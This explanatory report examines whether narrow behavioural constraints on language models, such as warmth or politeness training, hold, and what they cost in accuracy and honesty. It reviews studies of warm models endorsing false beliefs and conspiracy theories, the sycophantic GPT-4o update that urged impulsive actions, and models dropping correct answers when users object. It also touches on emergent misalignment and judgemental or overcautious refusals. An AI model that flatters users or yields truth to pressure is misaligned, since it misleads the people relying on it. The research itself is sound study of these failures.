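# Do narrow behavioural constraints on language models hold? Side effects, durability, capability costs and competition

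## What is a narrow behavioural constraint, and what could undo it?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then adjusts how it behaves, often one behaviour at a time. A behavioural constraint is a restriction or push that a developer applies to one kind of model behaviour, such as tone, hedging, flattery or refusal. The constraint is narrow if the developer means to change only that behaviour.

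Politeness is a simple case, as is the related trait of warmth, the degree to which a model's wording leads users to infer friendliness and good intent. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5's tone warmer after users complained that it felt cold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. OpenAI promised small touches like "Good question" or "Great start". In a post that Dataconomy (2025) reproduced, it reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

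OpenAI had a reason to check, because an update to an earlier model, GPT-4o, had made it noticeably more sycophantic. When OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, it told users in its *Model Release Notes* to expect better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In a passage quoted by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company also conceded that it had no deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy.

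A developer who makes a model more polite has to find out what else changed, whether the politeness will last, and whether rival developers will do the same or win customers by not doing so.

### How developers impose a constraint

The easiest method is a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before a conversation. The developer writes an instruction such as "be courteous" without changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. OpenAI used this method in January 2026 to give GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. Such a constraint is as easy to remove as it was to add, and users can counter it themselves by adjusting warmth and emoji use in the settings menu.

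Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights. The developer collects example answers in the desired style and trains the finished model to imitate them. The obvious way to change tone is to rewrite existing answers in the new tone and train on those. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, did this with 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, making the style of each answer warmer while keeping its content.

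In SFT, an example answer displays many features at once, and nothing in the training marks which one the developer cares about. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When they repeated the training with a system prompt that told the model to always respond in Spanish, the resulting model mostly wrote in capitals and not in Spanish under a neutral prompt. They attribute this to the system prompt making the Spanish unsurprising, which left less for training to change. The method is useful, but someone must first spot the unwanted trait in the data.

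In preference training, the developer supplies a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation, compares both probabilities with those of the starting model, so the result depends on how much training has widened the gap between them. A pair of answers that differ only in courtesy isolates courtesy better than a single example can. But if the courteous answers also tend to be longer, or to agree with the user more, training will also push the model towards longer answers and more agreement.

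In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a person, a program or another model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) used a common variant called GRPO. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of ten prompts, and the reward was a second model's rating of the wanted trait. The result therefore depends on which answers the scorer rates highly. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI attributed the GPT-4o episode to badly weighted feedback signals.

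The last method works inside the model while it runs. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. A developer can record the activations for polite text and for rude text, average each set, and subtract the rude average from the polite one to get a direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes makes the output more polite without changing the weights, and a larger multiple has a stronger effect. But the direction also includes any other differences between the two sets of text, which is the same problem as in the Spanish capitals example.

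These methods are not interchangeable. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that instruction-following, safety boundaries and personality often need different techniques and fail in different ways. Hunter and colleagues found that SFT and RL aimed at the same traits had different side effects. Developers also combine the methods, as in character training, which trains a model to show traits or values described in writing.

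### What the reinforcement-learning objective protects

RL on language models usually maximises a quantity with two parts:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. E is the average over prompts and answers. The model in training is π, and the model it started from is π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model writes answers that the starting model would very rarely have written. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

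Training penalises divergence from the starting model because the reward covers only what someone thought to score. If a developer rewards only politeness, the model may score best by thanking the user in every sentence and never answering the question. The penalty protects whatever the reward ignores, such as grammar, factual knowledge and habits from earlier training. This protection is crude because the penalty applies to every departure from the starting model, good or bad.

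It also leaves a gap, which a little algebra brings out. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best probability for an answer is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Two answers with the same reward keep the same relative odds as before training. At this optimum, training only shifts probability from low-reward answers to high-reward ones. If the starting model's polite answers were a little less accurate than its blunt ones, making polite answers more common will lower accuracy, even though the reward doesn't depend on accuracy and the divergence term is working as intended.

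### Axes, target traits and spillover

To measure this sort of thing, evaluators score a model on several axes. An axis is one dimension of behaviour or ability that they can score separately from the others: politeness is one, accuracy another. The target trait is the behaviour that a piece of training is meant to change. Spillover is the change in one trait caused by training aimed at another. For training aimed at trait A, the measure for trait B is

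S(A→B) = (score on B after training for A) − (score on B before)

When A and B are the same trait, S shows whether the training worked at all.

In this example with invented numbers, a model is polite in half of its answers. 80% of the polite answers and 90% of the blunt ones are accurate, or 85% overall. The developer gives a reward of 1 for a polite answer and 0 for a blunt one, sets β at 0.5, and reaches the exact optimum. The odds of a polite answer rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. The last column of the table shows the result of rewarding accuracy in the same way instead.

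| Invented scores | Before | After training for politeness | After training for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite answers | 50.0% | 88.1% | 47.5% |
| Accurate answers | 85.0% | 81.2% | 97.7% |

So S(politeness→politeness) is +38.1 points and S(politeness→accuracy) is −3.8. In the other direction, S(accuracy→politeness) is −2.5, so spillover need not be symmetric even in a model this simple. Actual training seldom reaches the optimum, and it changes the model's internals in ways that the arithmetic leaves out. Real spillover can therefore be larger or smaller than this calculation suggests, or have the opposite sign.

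Hunter and colleagues use the same subtraction on rescaled scores. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for a trait. They convert the ratings to log-odds, average them over the test prompts and divide by the spread of the results for that trait. Log-odds give more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. Rises from 50 to 59 and from 90 to 99 are both nine points, but in log-odds the second is more than five times as large. This weighting seems right for rare behaviours, where going from one lapse in ten to one in a hundred is a big change.

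Both the judge and the baseline can distort the measurement. When Ahmed and colleagues had models grade answers against OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm, the judges marked answers down for explaining how to perform CPR, because the rule as worded called for disclaimers and generic advice. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on data meant to teach no particular trait also changed the scores, so a simple before-and-after comparison can make politeness training look responsible for changes that any training would have caused.

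### How many traits developers set at once

Developers always adjust more than one behaviour at a time. For example, the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published behaviour specification, has separate entries for warmth, directness, curiosity and professionalism (OpenAI, 2025). It includes politeness under professionalism, saying that answers should be polite enough to show to a coworker or a doctor. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently in August 2026.

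Each entry carries a level of authority. Root-level rules, such as the ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction, apply whatever anyone writes in the conversation. Professional tone is only a guideline, and a user can override it without explicitly asking. For example, someone who opens with "yooooooooo" should get a casual greeting back. OpenAI intends users to be able to undo the politeness constraint, so a polite model that turns casual in response to a user's tone has not failed.

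*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) divided the specification into 225 focus areas and tested models on them with 596 prompts. A grader model rated each answer from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are simple and the scores don't weight rules by importance.

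If every focus area counted as an axis, there would be 50,400 ordered pairs along which training for one could disturb another. The test set has fewer than three prompts per area. Hunter and colleagues tried to measure spillover systematically and covered 24 traits, or 552 pairs. A model can also score well overall but badly on one axis. In the *SpecEval* tests, Anthropic's Claude models did better overall on OpenAI's specification than OpenAI's own models did, but they scored poorly on refusal style because many of their refusals were long and could come across as judgemental.

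### What can happen to a constraint

A constraint may spread beyond its training examples as developers intended. For example, training a model to answer customer-service questions politely can also make it polite when answering medical questions, or when using a language that the training data did not include. Developers rely on this because no training set covers every situation in which a model will be used.

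The effects of a narrow constraint may also spread harmfully to other behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models they trained for warmth made more factual errors. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's understanding of what it is. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might generalise from the rule to being the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. This is the developer's stated understanding, illustrated with a hypothetical case, and the document reports no experiment to support it. The most extreme form of harmful spread is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad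 examples. When the harm is a loss of general capability, it is usually called an alignment tax.

The constraint may instead apply only in the context where the developer introduced it. This is usually what the developer wanted for tone, but it can be a failure for refusals. A model that declines a dangerous request in chat but carries it out as part of a coding task has learned the constraint too narrowly.

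Finally, several things may undo the constraint. Later training, such as the developer's next update or a customer's fine-tuning, can weaken or remove it. Durability is how well a trained behaviour survives such training. A model with new abilities can also face situations that its original training didn't cover. Users can switch the behaviour off or move to a model without it, which competitors can offer. In the Model Spec, OpenAI gives outside developers wide latitude because it expects that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". If so, the same competition should also put pressure on OpenAI's own restrictions.

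A score on the target trait alone cannot distinguish these outcomes. The invented model whose politeness rose from 50% to 88.1% would get the same score if its accuracy had held steady, if its politeness vanished on every prompt unlike the test prompts, or if a customer's fine-tuning were going to erase the politeness next month. Detecting harmful spread requires scores on the other axes from before and after the constraint was added. Telling a broad constraint from a narrow one requires testing politeness in unfamiliar settings, and checking durability requires repeating those tests after further training. Evidence of the pull of users and competitors comes from what people choose and what rival companies release, not from tests of the model.

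## Does making a model warmer make it less accurate?

In the warmth experiment mentioned above, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to answer more warmly and compared each with its original version on questions with a known right answer (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026). The warm versions made more mistakes on average, but the increase varied greatly between models, and a paper from October 2026 disputes that warmth was the cause.

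### How the researchers made the models warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. The researchers sorted the conversations by type of request (factual, creative, technical, advice, refusals and other) and sampled equally from each type, so that the training wouldn't also push the models towards one kind of task or teach them to stop refusing. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing the 3,667 answers. GPT-4o rewrote the answers, under instructions to leave the facts unchanged, and the researchers checked 50 of the rewrites by hand.

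The new style went well beyond the ordinary politeness a developer might want, such as "please" and "good question". The instructions in Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 preprint called for messages "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance, an inclusive "we" and validation of the user's feelings.

The five models were Llama-8b and Llama-70b from Meta, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b from Alibaba and GPT-4o from OpenAI (8b means 8 billion weights). The researchers tracked warmth during training by using an older model, GPT-2, to calculate how much more likely a piece of text was after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply over the first two epochs, or passes through the training data, and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two epochs. Human raters also judged the new versions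 warmer.

The accuracy tests came from four existing question sets. MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and Disinfo covers conspiracy theories and similar false claims. The researchers used 500 questions from each set except Disinfo, which has only 125. The models answered in their own words and GPT-4o graded the answers. Two of the researchers graded a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in 86% and 90% of cases.

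The grading was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if any part of it matched the right answer. Some answers from warm models still failed. The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. The original model said yes, while the warm one replied that there were "lots of differing opinions".

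### How much accuracy did the models lose?

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA, a simple average of 6.8 points. Ibrahim and colleagues give a main figure of 7.43 points, from a logistic regression that estimates the chance of a wrong answer while allowing for differences between models and question sets.

The researchers also repeated the questions with a personal remark added. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. In another variation, the gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London".

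Most of the 11-point gap comes from a general loss of accuracy rather than sycophancy. In the same regression, which the preprint reports in full, warm models made 7.6 points more errors even when the user stated no belief. When the user stated a false belief, the gap grew by about 3.4 points.

The averages also hide large differences between models. This table gives the rise in errors for each model, in percentage points, from the preprint's results.

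| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Llama-8b lost almost no accuracy on plain questions, while Mistral-Small lost 15 points. When users were sad, the gap widened for both Llama models and Qwen-32b but narrowed for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. So warm models do worst with sad users on average, but this holds for only three of the five models individually.

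The abstract of the *Nature* article reports error rates 10 to 30 points higher, but the average increase was 7.43 points, and the range fits only the worse results. The preprint covers five models under 18 conditions each, and errors rose by ten points or more in about a third of the 90 combinations. All but four of those increases were in Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. Only Qwen-32b's errors ever rose by more than 20 points, and its largest increase, 27.5 points, came when a sad user stated a false belief. GPT-4o's increases stayed between about 2 and 8 points in every condition.

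The press release then presented percentage-point changes as percentages, describing the warm models as "up to 30% less accurate" and as making "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". These measures aren't equivalent. On plain questions, the five original models averaged 81.3% correct and the warm ones 74.6%, a drop of 6.8 percentage points (figures are rounded). That is 8% fewer right answers and 36% more wrong ones.

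All three figures describe the same result, so "30% less accurate" is far too high for the typical case and "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes" is too low. The article's own relative figure is a 60% rise in errors. This is higher than 36% because the researchers calculated the relative rise for each question set and then averaged the rises. Sets with few errors initially, such as Disinfo, pull that average up.

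### What the controls rule out

The researchers first tested whether the training had damaged general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, four of the five models moved by about two points or less, while Llama-8b fell by 8.6. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, no model fell by more than three points. This makes it unlikely that the warm models had simply lost knowledge. Mistral-Small did worst on plain open-ended questions, yet its MMLU score was the same before and after training. Llama-8b, whose MMLU score fell the most, did better than Mistral-Small on the open-ended questions.

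The warm and original models refused harmful requests from the AdvBench test set at rates that differed by no more than two percentage points. This suggests that weakened safeguards don't explain why the warm models were readier to go along with conspiracy theories.

Refusals did fall on the medical questions, however. The original Llama models declined 633 and 708 of the 14,000 prompts put to each, while their warm versions declined about 50. Because the researchers left refusals out of the MedQA scores, they graded the warm versions on some questions that the originals had declined. Even if all these extra answers were wrong, they would raise the MedQA error rate by less than five points for two of the five models.

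Answer length explains very little of the accuracy gap. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters and the original models' averaged 877, and shorter answers were slightly more often wrong. Adjusting for length shrank the gap from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with answers that GPT-4o had made direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. Qwen-32b and GPT-4o changed little, and Llama-70b improved. If training on these conversations lowered accuracy whatever the tone of the answers, the cold models should have got worse too.

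This control has weaknesses, some of which Ibrahim and colleagues point out. The warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. In particular, the instructions for the cold answers asked for efficient and clear information, which might itself improve accuracy. Training the cold version of GPT-4o was also unstable, so the researchers used a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step. This gave the model less opportunity to lose accuracy. The researchers also did not train any model on the same conversations with the original answers unchanged, which would have been the most natural comparison.

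The last control used no training, only a system prompt with the same warmth instructions, given to Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Any loss of accuracy therefore can't be a side effect of training. In the preprint's averages, Qwen-32b lost 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b gained 4 points on plain questions, and its largest loss was just under 4, when a sad user stated a false belief. The *Nature* article reports larger drops in some conditions, up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. So warmth can lower accuracy without any change to the weights, but the effect is weaker than with training, and Llama-70b sometimes became more accurate.

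### Why warmth and accuracy might conflict

People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and language models learn from what people write. If warm wording and evasion tend to appear together in that text, training a model to use warm wording may also make it more evasive. This is one of two explanations Ibrahim and colleagues suggest.

The other explanation is that human raters reward warmth over correctness during preference training. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. This follows the same logic as the formula in the previous section. No raters took part in the warmth training, so if this explanation is right, the models must have learned the link between warmth and agreement during their developers' earlier training.

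Cognitive scientists have a more exact description of the conflict. In 2020 Yoon and colleagues published a model of polite speech in which a speaker weighs three aims: being informative, being kind, and appearing to be both. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, applied it to language models. Suppose that a friend has baked a cake and asks what you think of it. You would give it s stars out of five. The value to you of making a remark u is

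U(u) = ω_inf · log P(s | u) + ω_soc · E[ stars | u ] + ω_pre · log P(φ | u)

P(s | u) is the probability that your friend works out your true rating from the remark. E[stars | u] is the rating your friend will expect after hearing it, which stands for how good the remark makes them feel. In the last term, φ is the balance between honesty and kindness that you want to be seen to have, from 0 for all kindness to 1 for all honesty, and P(φ | u) is the probability that your friend infers this balance. The three ω weights set how much each aim matters. You choose a remark with probability proportional to exp(α · U), so the remark with the highest U is the most likely, and a larger α makes the choice more consistent.

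The numbers in the following example are invented. The cake deserves one star, and the speaker doesn't care about appearances, so ω_pre is zero.

| Remark | Chance that the friend infers one star | Stars the friend expects | Value with weights of 0.8 on information, 0.2 on kindness | Value with 0.5 on each | Value with 0.2 on information, 0.8 on kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.06** | 0.49 | 0.92 |
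| "It wasn't amazing" | 40% | 2.0 | −0.33 | **0.54** | 1.42 |
| "It was amazing" | 1% | 4.7 | −2.74 | 0.05 | **2.84** |

As the speaker gives more weight to kindness, the best remark changes from the blunt truth to a hedge and then to a falsehood, though what the speaker knows about the cake stays the same. This would be consistent with the MMLU results, where warm models still had the knowledge that they failed to use in conversation.

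Yoon and colleagues found that people who want to be both informative and kind hedge, for example by calling a one-star cake "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same situations and eight possible remarks to choose from, then worked out which weights on goals such as being informative and being kind best explained the models' choices.

By default the models leaned towards appearing informative, and more so when they reasoned before answering. When a prompt told them to make the listener feel good, the weight on information fell, the weight on appearances rose, and φ moved sharply towards appearing kind. The shift was larger than in people given similar instructions. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, in which a speaker wants to seem kind but puts little weight on either informing the listener or actually being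 kind.

They also followed two smaller open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through preference training. Training on data that emphasised harmlessness made the models give more weight to kindness, while data that emphasised instruction-following and truthfulness made them give more to information. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model had a larger and more lasting effect than the choice of data or training method, which may partly explain why the five models in the *Nature* experiment reacted so differently to the same 3,667 answers.

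This work describes the trade-off but doesn't prove that there has to be one. The ω weights are shares of a whole, so giving more weight to kindness necessarily leaves less for something else. The cognitive model also implies that kindness reduces accuracy only when the truth is unwelcome. If the cake deserves five stars, the kind remark and the honest remark are the same. This fits the extra errors that appeared when users stated a false belief, since correcting them might have caused offence, but it fits the larger loss on plain questions much less well. Telling someone which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born in (a TriviaQA question) wouldn't hurt their feelings, yet warm models did worse on such questions too. Something else probably contributed, and one candidate is the training data.

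### Would any training on this data have done the same?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing control. They built a larger version of the ShareGPT dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and used three models of about 8 billion weights each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They trained one version of each model on the original answers, with no change of tone, and another on warm rewrites made with Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt.

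The models trained on the original answers got worse by about as much as the warm ones. Averaged over the three models, training on the original answers lowered scores by 7 points on TruthfulQA, 7 on TriviaQA and 5 on MedQA, while training on the warm answers lowered them by 6, 7 and 5. In some cases the original answers did much more damage, as with the DeepSeek model, whose TriviaQA score fell by 14 points, against 5 for the warm answers. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT consists of long, rambling exchanges, whereas the tests consist of single questions that need precise answers.

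This is a serious objection, but it doesn't overturn the *Nature* result, for two reasons. The first is that cold training on the same kind of conversations didn't make Qwen-32b or GPT-4o less accurate and made Llama-70b more accurate, which is hard to explain if the conversations themselves were the problem. Llama-8b is the only model that both groups trained, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't include it in the cold control. Small models may well lose accuracy from any training on this data, while larger ones lose it only from the warm version.

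The other reason is that the two groups measured accuracy differently. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and marked TriviaQA answers by whether they matched the expected wording. In the *Nature* experiment, the losses appeared in open-ended conversation and mostly vanished on multiple-choice questions, so multiple-choice tests may be poorly suited to detecting an effect of tone.

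Another experiment in the same paper offers some support for the original claim. Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples, most of them from the same sources as their tests, and produced two sets of answers to the same prompts. One was warm throughout. The other used what they call adaptive tone, which varied by subject: direct for mathematics, firm where a user might want agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. Warm training now did little harm to factual scores. On Llama it left TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA unchanged, although training on examples similar to those in a test is bound to protect the score on it.

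The results for honesty were different. Shi and colleagues measured honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has expressed elsewhere. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 55 | 62 |

The warm version did worst every time. With only 125 questions, the 7-point gap between the two DeepSeek versions could be chance, but the gaps of 15 and 29 points are harder to attribute to chance. Both versions were trained on the same prompts, so a mismatch between the training prompts and the test can't explain the difference. Honesty and factual recall also declined in a preliminary RL run that rewarded one 7-billion-parameter model for empathy.

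The two papers suggest that warmth training can lower accuracy and honesty, but that the 7.43-point figure may overstate the loss due to warmth, particularly in small models. Training Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the unaltered ShareGPT answers would largely settle the question, but neither group did this.

### Evidence from prompts

Making a model warmer through prompts avoids the dispute over training data, because prompts don't change the model's weights. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, five system prompts of increasing warmth and tested it on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Accuracy fell at each step, from 91.5% with a plain prompt to 84.6% with the warmest. The mildest of the warm prompts asked for a polite, approachable tone with an occasional "Good question!", which is close to what OpenAI promised for GPT-5. Accuracy with that prompt was 89.6%,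 about two points lower than with the plain prompt.

Llama-8b, by contrast, improved in mathematics from 39% to 65% with the warmest prompt, which Ibrahim and colleagues had written, but its medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the long prompt happened to help the model reason through the mathematics. If so, some of the apparent effects of tone in these experiments come from using a longer and more detailed prompt.

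Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested a related trait, agreeableness. They had 13 small open models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and respond to 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and invited agreement. They scored each character's agreeableness with a standard personality questionnaire. In 9 of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation was highest in Llama-8b, at 0.87, but negative in the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, at −0.48.

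But most of the models agreed with users less when playing a character than when answering as an ordinary assistant. Llama-8b's agreement score fell from 0.36 as an assistant to an average of 0.05 in character. Agreeable characters were more sycophantic than disagreeable ones, but often less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant. The prompts also asked about matters of opinion, so agreement wasn't necessarily an error. Shah and colleagues have good evidence that agreeableness and flattery go together in most small models, but this doesn't show that warmth makes models less accurate.

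### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has the same effect. They used plain SFT, whereas large developers combine several methods and can check for side effects as they go. All five models they tested date from 2024. Messages that combine a personal disclosure, a strong emotion and a factual question may also be rare in practice. But their training conversations were fairly ordinary, and companies building companion apps would probably use much more intimate ones. These companies often rely on simple fine-tuning, so the results may apply to them more directly than to OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 became warmer without becoming more sycophantic is a possible counterexample, but it rests on internal tests.

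The researchers suggest two remedies: rewarding warmth and accuracy together, and training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work. The adaptive training by Shi and colleagues comes closest to a trial. It produced more honest models than constant warmth did, as the MASK scores show, and on Llama it reduced agreement with users' stated opinions, though only from 96% of cases to 90%. (Attempts to train sycophancy away directly are the subject of the next section.)

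Adaptive tone raised empathy scores less reliably than constant warmth did. It also mostly avoids the hard case of being warm and honest at once, as a therapist is when gently contradicting a distressed client. A model can learn to be warm about grief and direct about arithmetic without learning to do both together. Shi and colleagues list RL that scores empathy and correctness together as future work.

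## Does suppressing one form of sycophancy suppress the others?

If a constraint spreads at all, it should spread to behaviours closely related to its target. Sycophancy is a good test because it takes several forms, which researchers have measured separately. For example, a model may adopt a wrong answer that the user suggests with the question, or drop a right answer when the user objects. In experiments from 2026, training against one form sometimes reduced another and sometimes left it mostly intact. The training also made some models ignore corrections they should have accepted.

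### Hints and objections

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point in training at which sycophancy appears. It tested 13 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from five lineages (OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each lineage starts from a base model, which has had no post-training (SFT, preference training or RL).

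The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". For each question, Yao and colleagues calculated how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one:

gap = log[ p(own answer) / p(suggested answer) ]

The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks this gap. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and the push is 2, so the model switches. After post-training, the gap is 6 and the push is 3, so the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion moves it more than before.

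These numbers are invented, but post-training did make the typical gap 2 to 20 times larger. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models, even though they were no less open to influence. A developer who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had reduced sycophancy. The larger gaps also make wrong answers harder to correct.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Post-training changed the size of these effects but rarely their order. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between kinds of claim in each lineage and question set, and the direction was the same in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this is not deference, since just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options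 is B") had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it.

The result was different when the user objected to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", giving no reason and no alternative. OLMo-2's base model stopped giving usable answers after the objection, which left three base models to measure. These dropped at most 20% of their correct answers at every level of certainty, except that Qwen2.5 dropped more when it was least certain. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model. The released models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the questions they were least sure of.

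Post-trained models changed their answers even more often when the objection named an alternative. The sentence "I think the answer is X" changed 12–52% of their correct answers when it came before the question, and 61–100% when it came as a reply to the model's answer. High confidence did little to prevent these changes in most of the models, and OLMo-2 changed its answer to every one of the questions it had been most confident about.

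If models learn to give way to objections in post-training, better post-training data might stop it. But base models already defer to hints, so the same fix would not necessarily reduce that deference. No single stage of post-training accounts for giving way to objections either. Tülu-3 gave way to bare objections most after SFT, and preference training then reduced this, while OLMo-2 got worse at every stage.

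### Does the problem start before post-training?

Huang and Cai (2026) partly disagree in another study from October 2026, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, most from before post-training, on short moral accounts, such as one by a person who puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user disagree, challenge the verdict without proposing another, or make a neutral remark. They counted only verdict changes beyond the number that followed the neutral remark.

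In most lineages, models both deferred to opinions and gave way to objections before post-training began. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance that the model would change its verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. 2,000 training steps later, after the developers had introduced data containing instructions, the effect was 59 points. Apertus 8B changed little until supervised fine-tuning, when the effect rose from 10 points to 27. Across 29 lineages, the effect typically changed by 11 points between the base and released models, growing in some lineages and shrinking in others.

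The difference in design may explain part of the conflict. Huang and Cai's questions have only two possible verdicts, so objecting to one implies the other. Yao and colleagues mostly used questions with four options, and their base models gave way more on the question set with two. Models may also give up a verdict more readily when someone else wrote it for them than when they chose it themselves. Post-training seems to make models give way more to bare objections on factual questions, but it probably doesn't create the whole behaviour.

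Huang and Cai also found that post-training greatly affected which questions a model gives way on. Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and another company's Hermes-3 come from the same base model. On the peanut story, Hermes-3's chance of changing its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when it was given an opposing opinion, while the chance for Meta's model rose only from 49% to 60%.

Huang and Cai identified the 20% of questions on which the released Tülu-3 70B was most sensitive to pressure, then tried to predict them from other models. Predictions from the same model's checkpoint after preference training were 90% correct, while those from a model with the same base but different post-training were 50% correct. Random guesses would be 20% correct. Two models with the same average score can therefore fail on different questions, so a test set built around one model's failures may miss many of the other's.

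### How neutral data can make a model sycophantic

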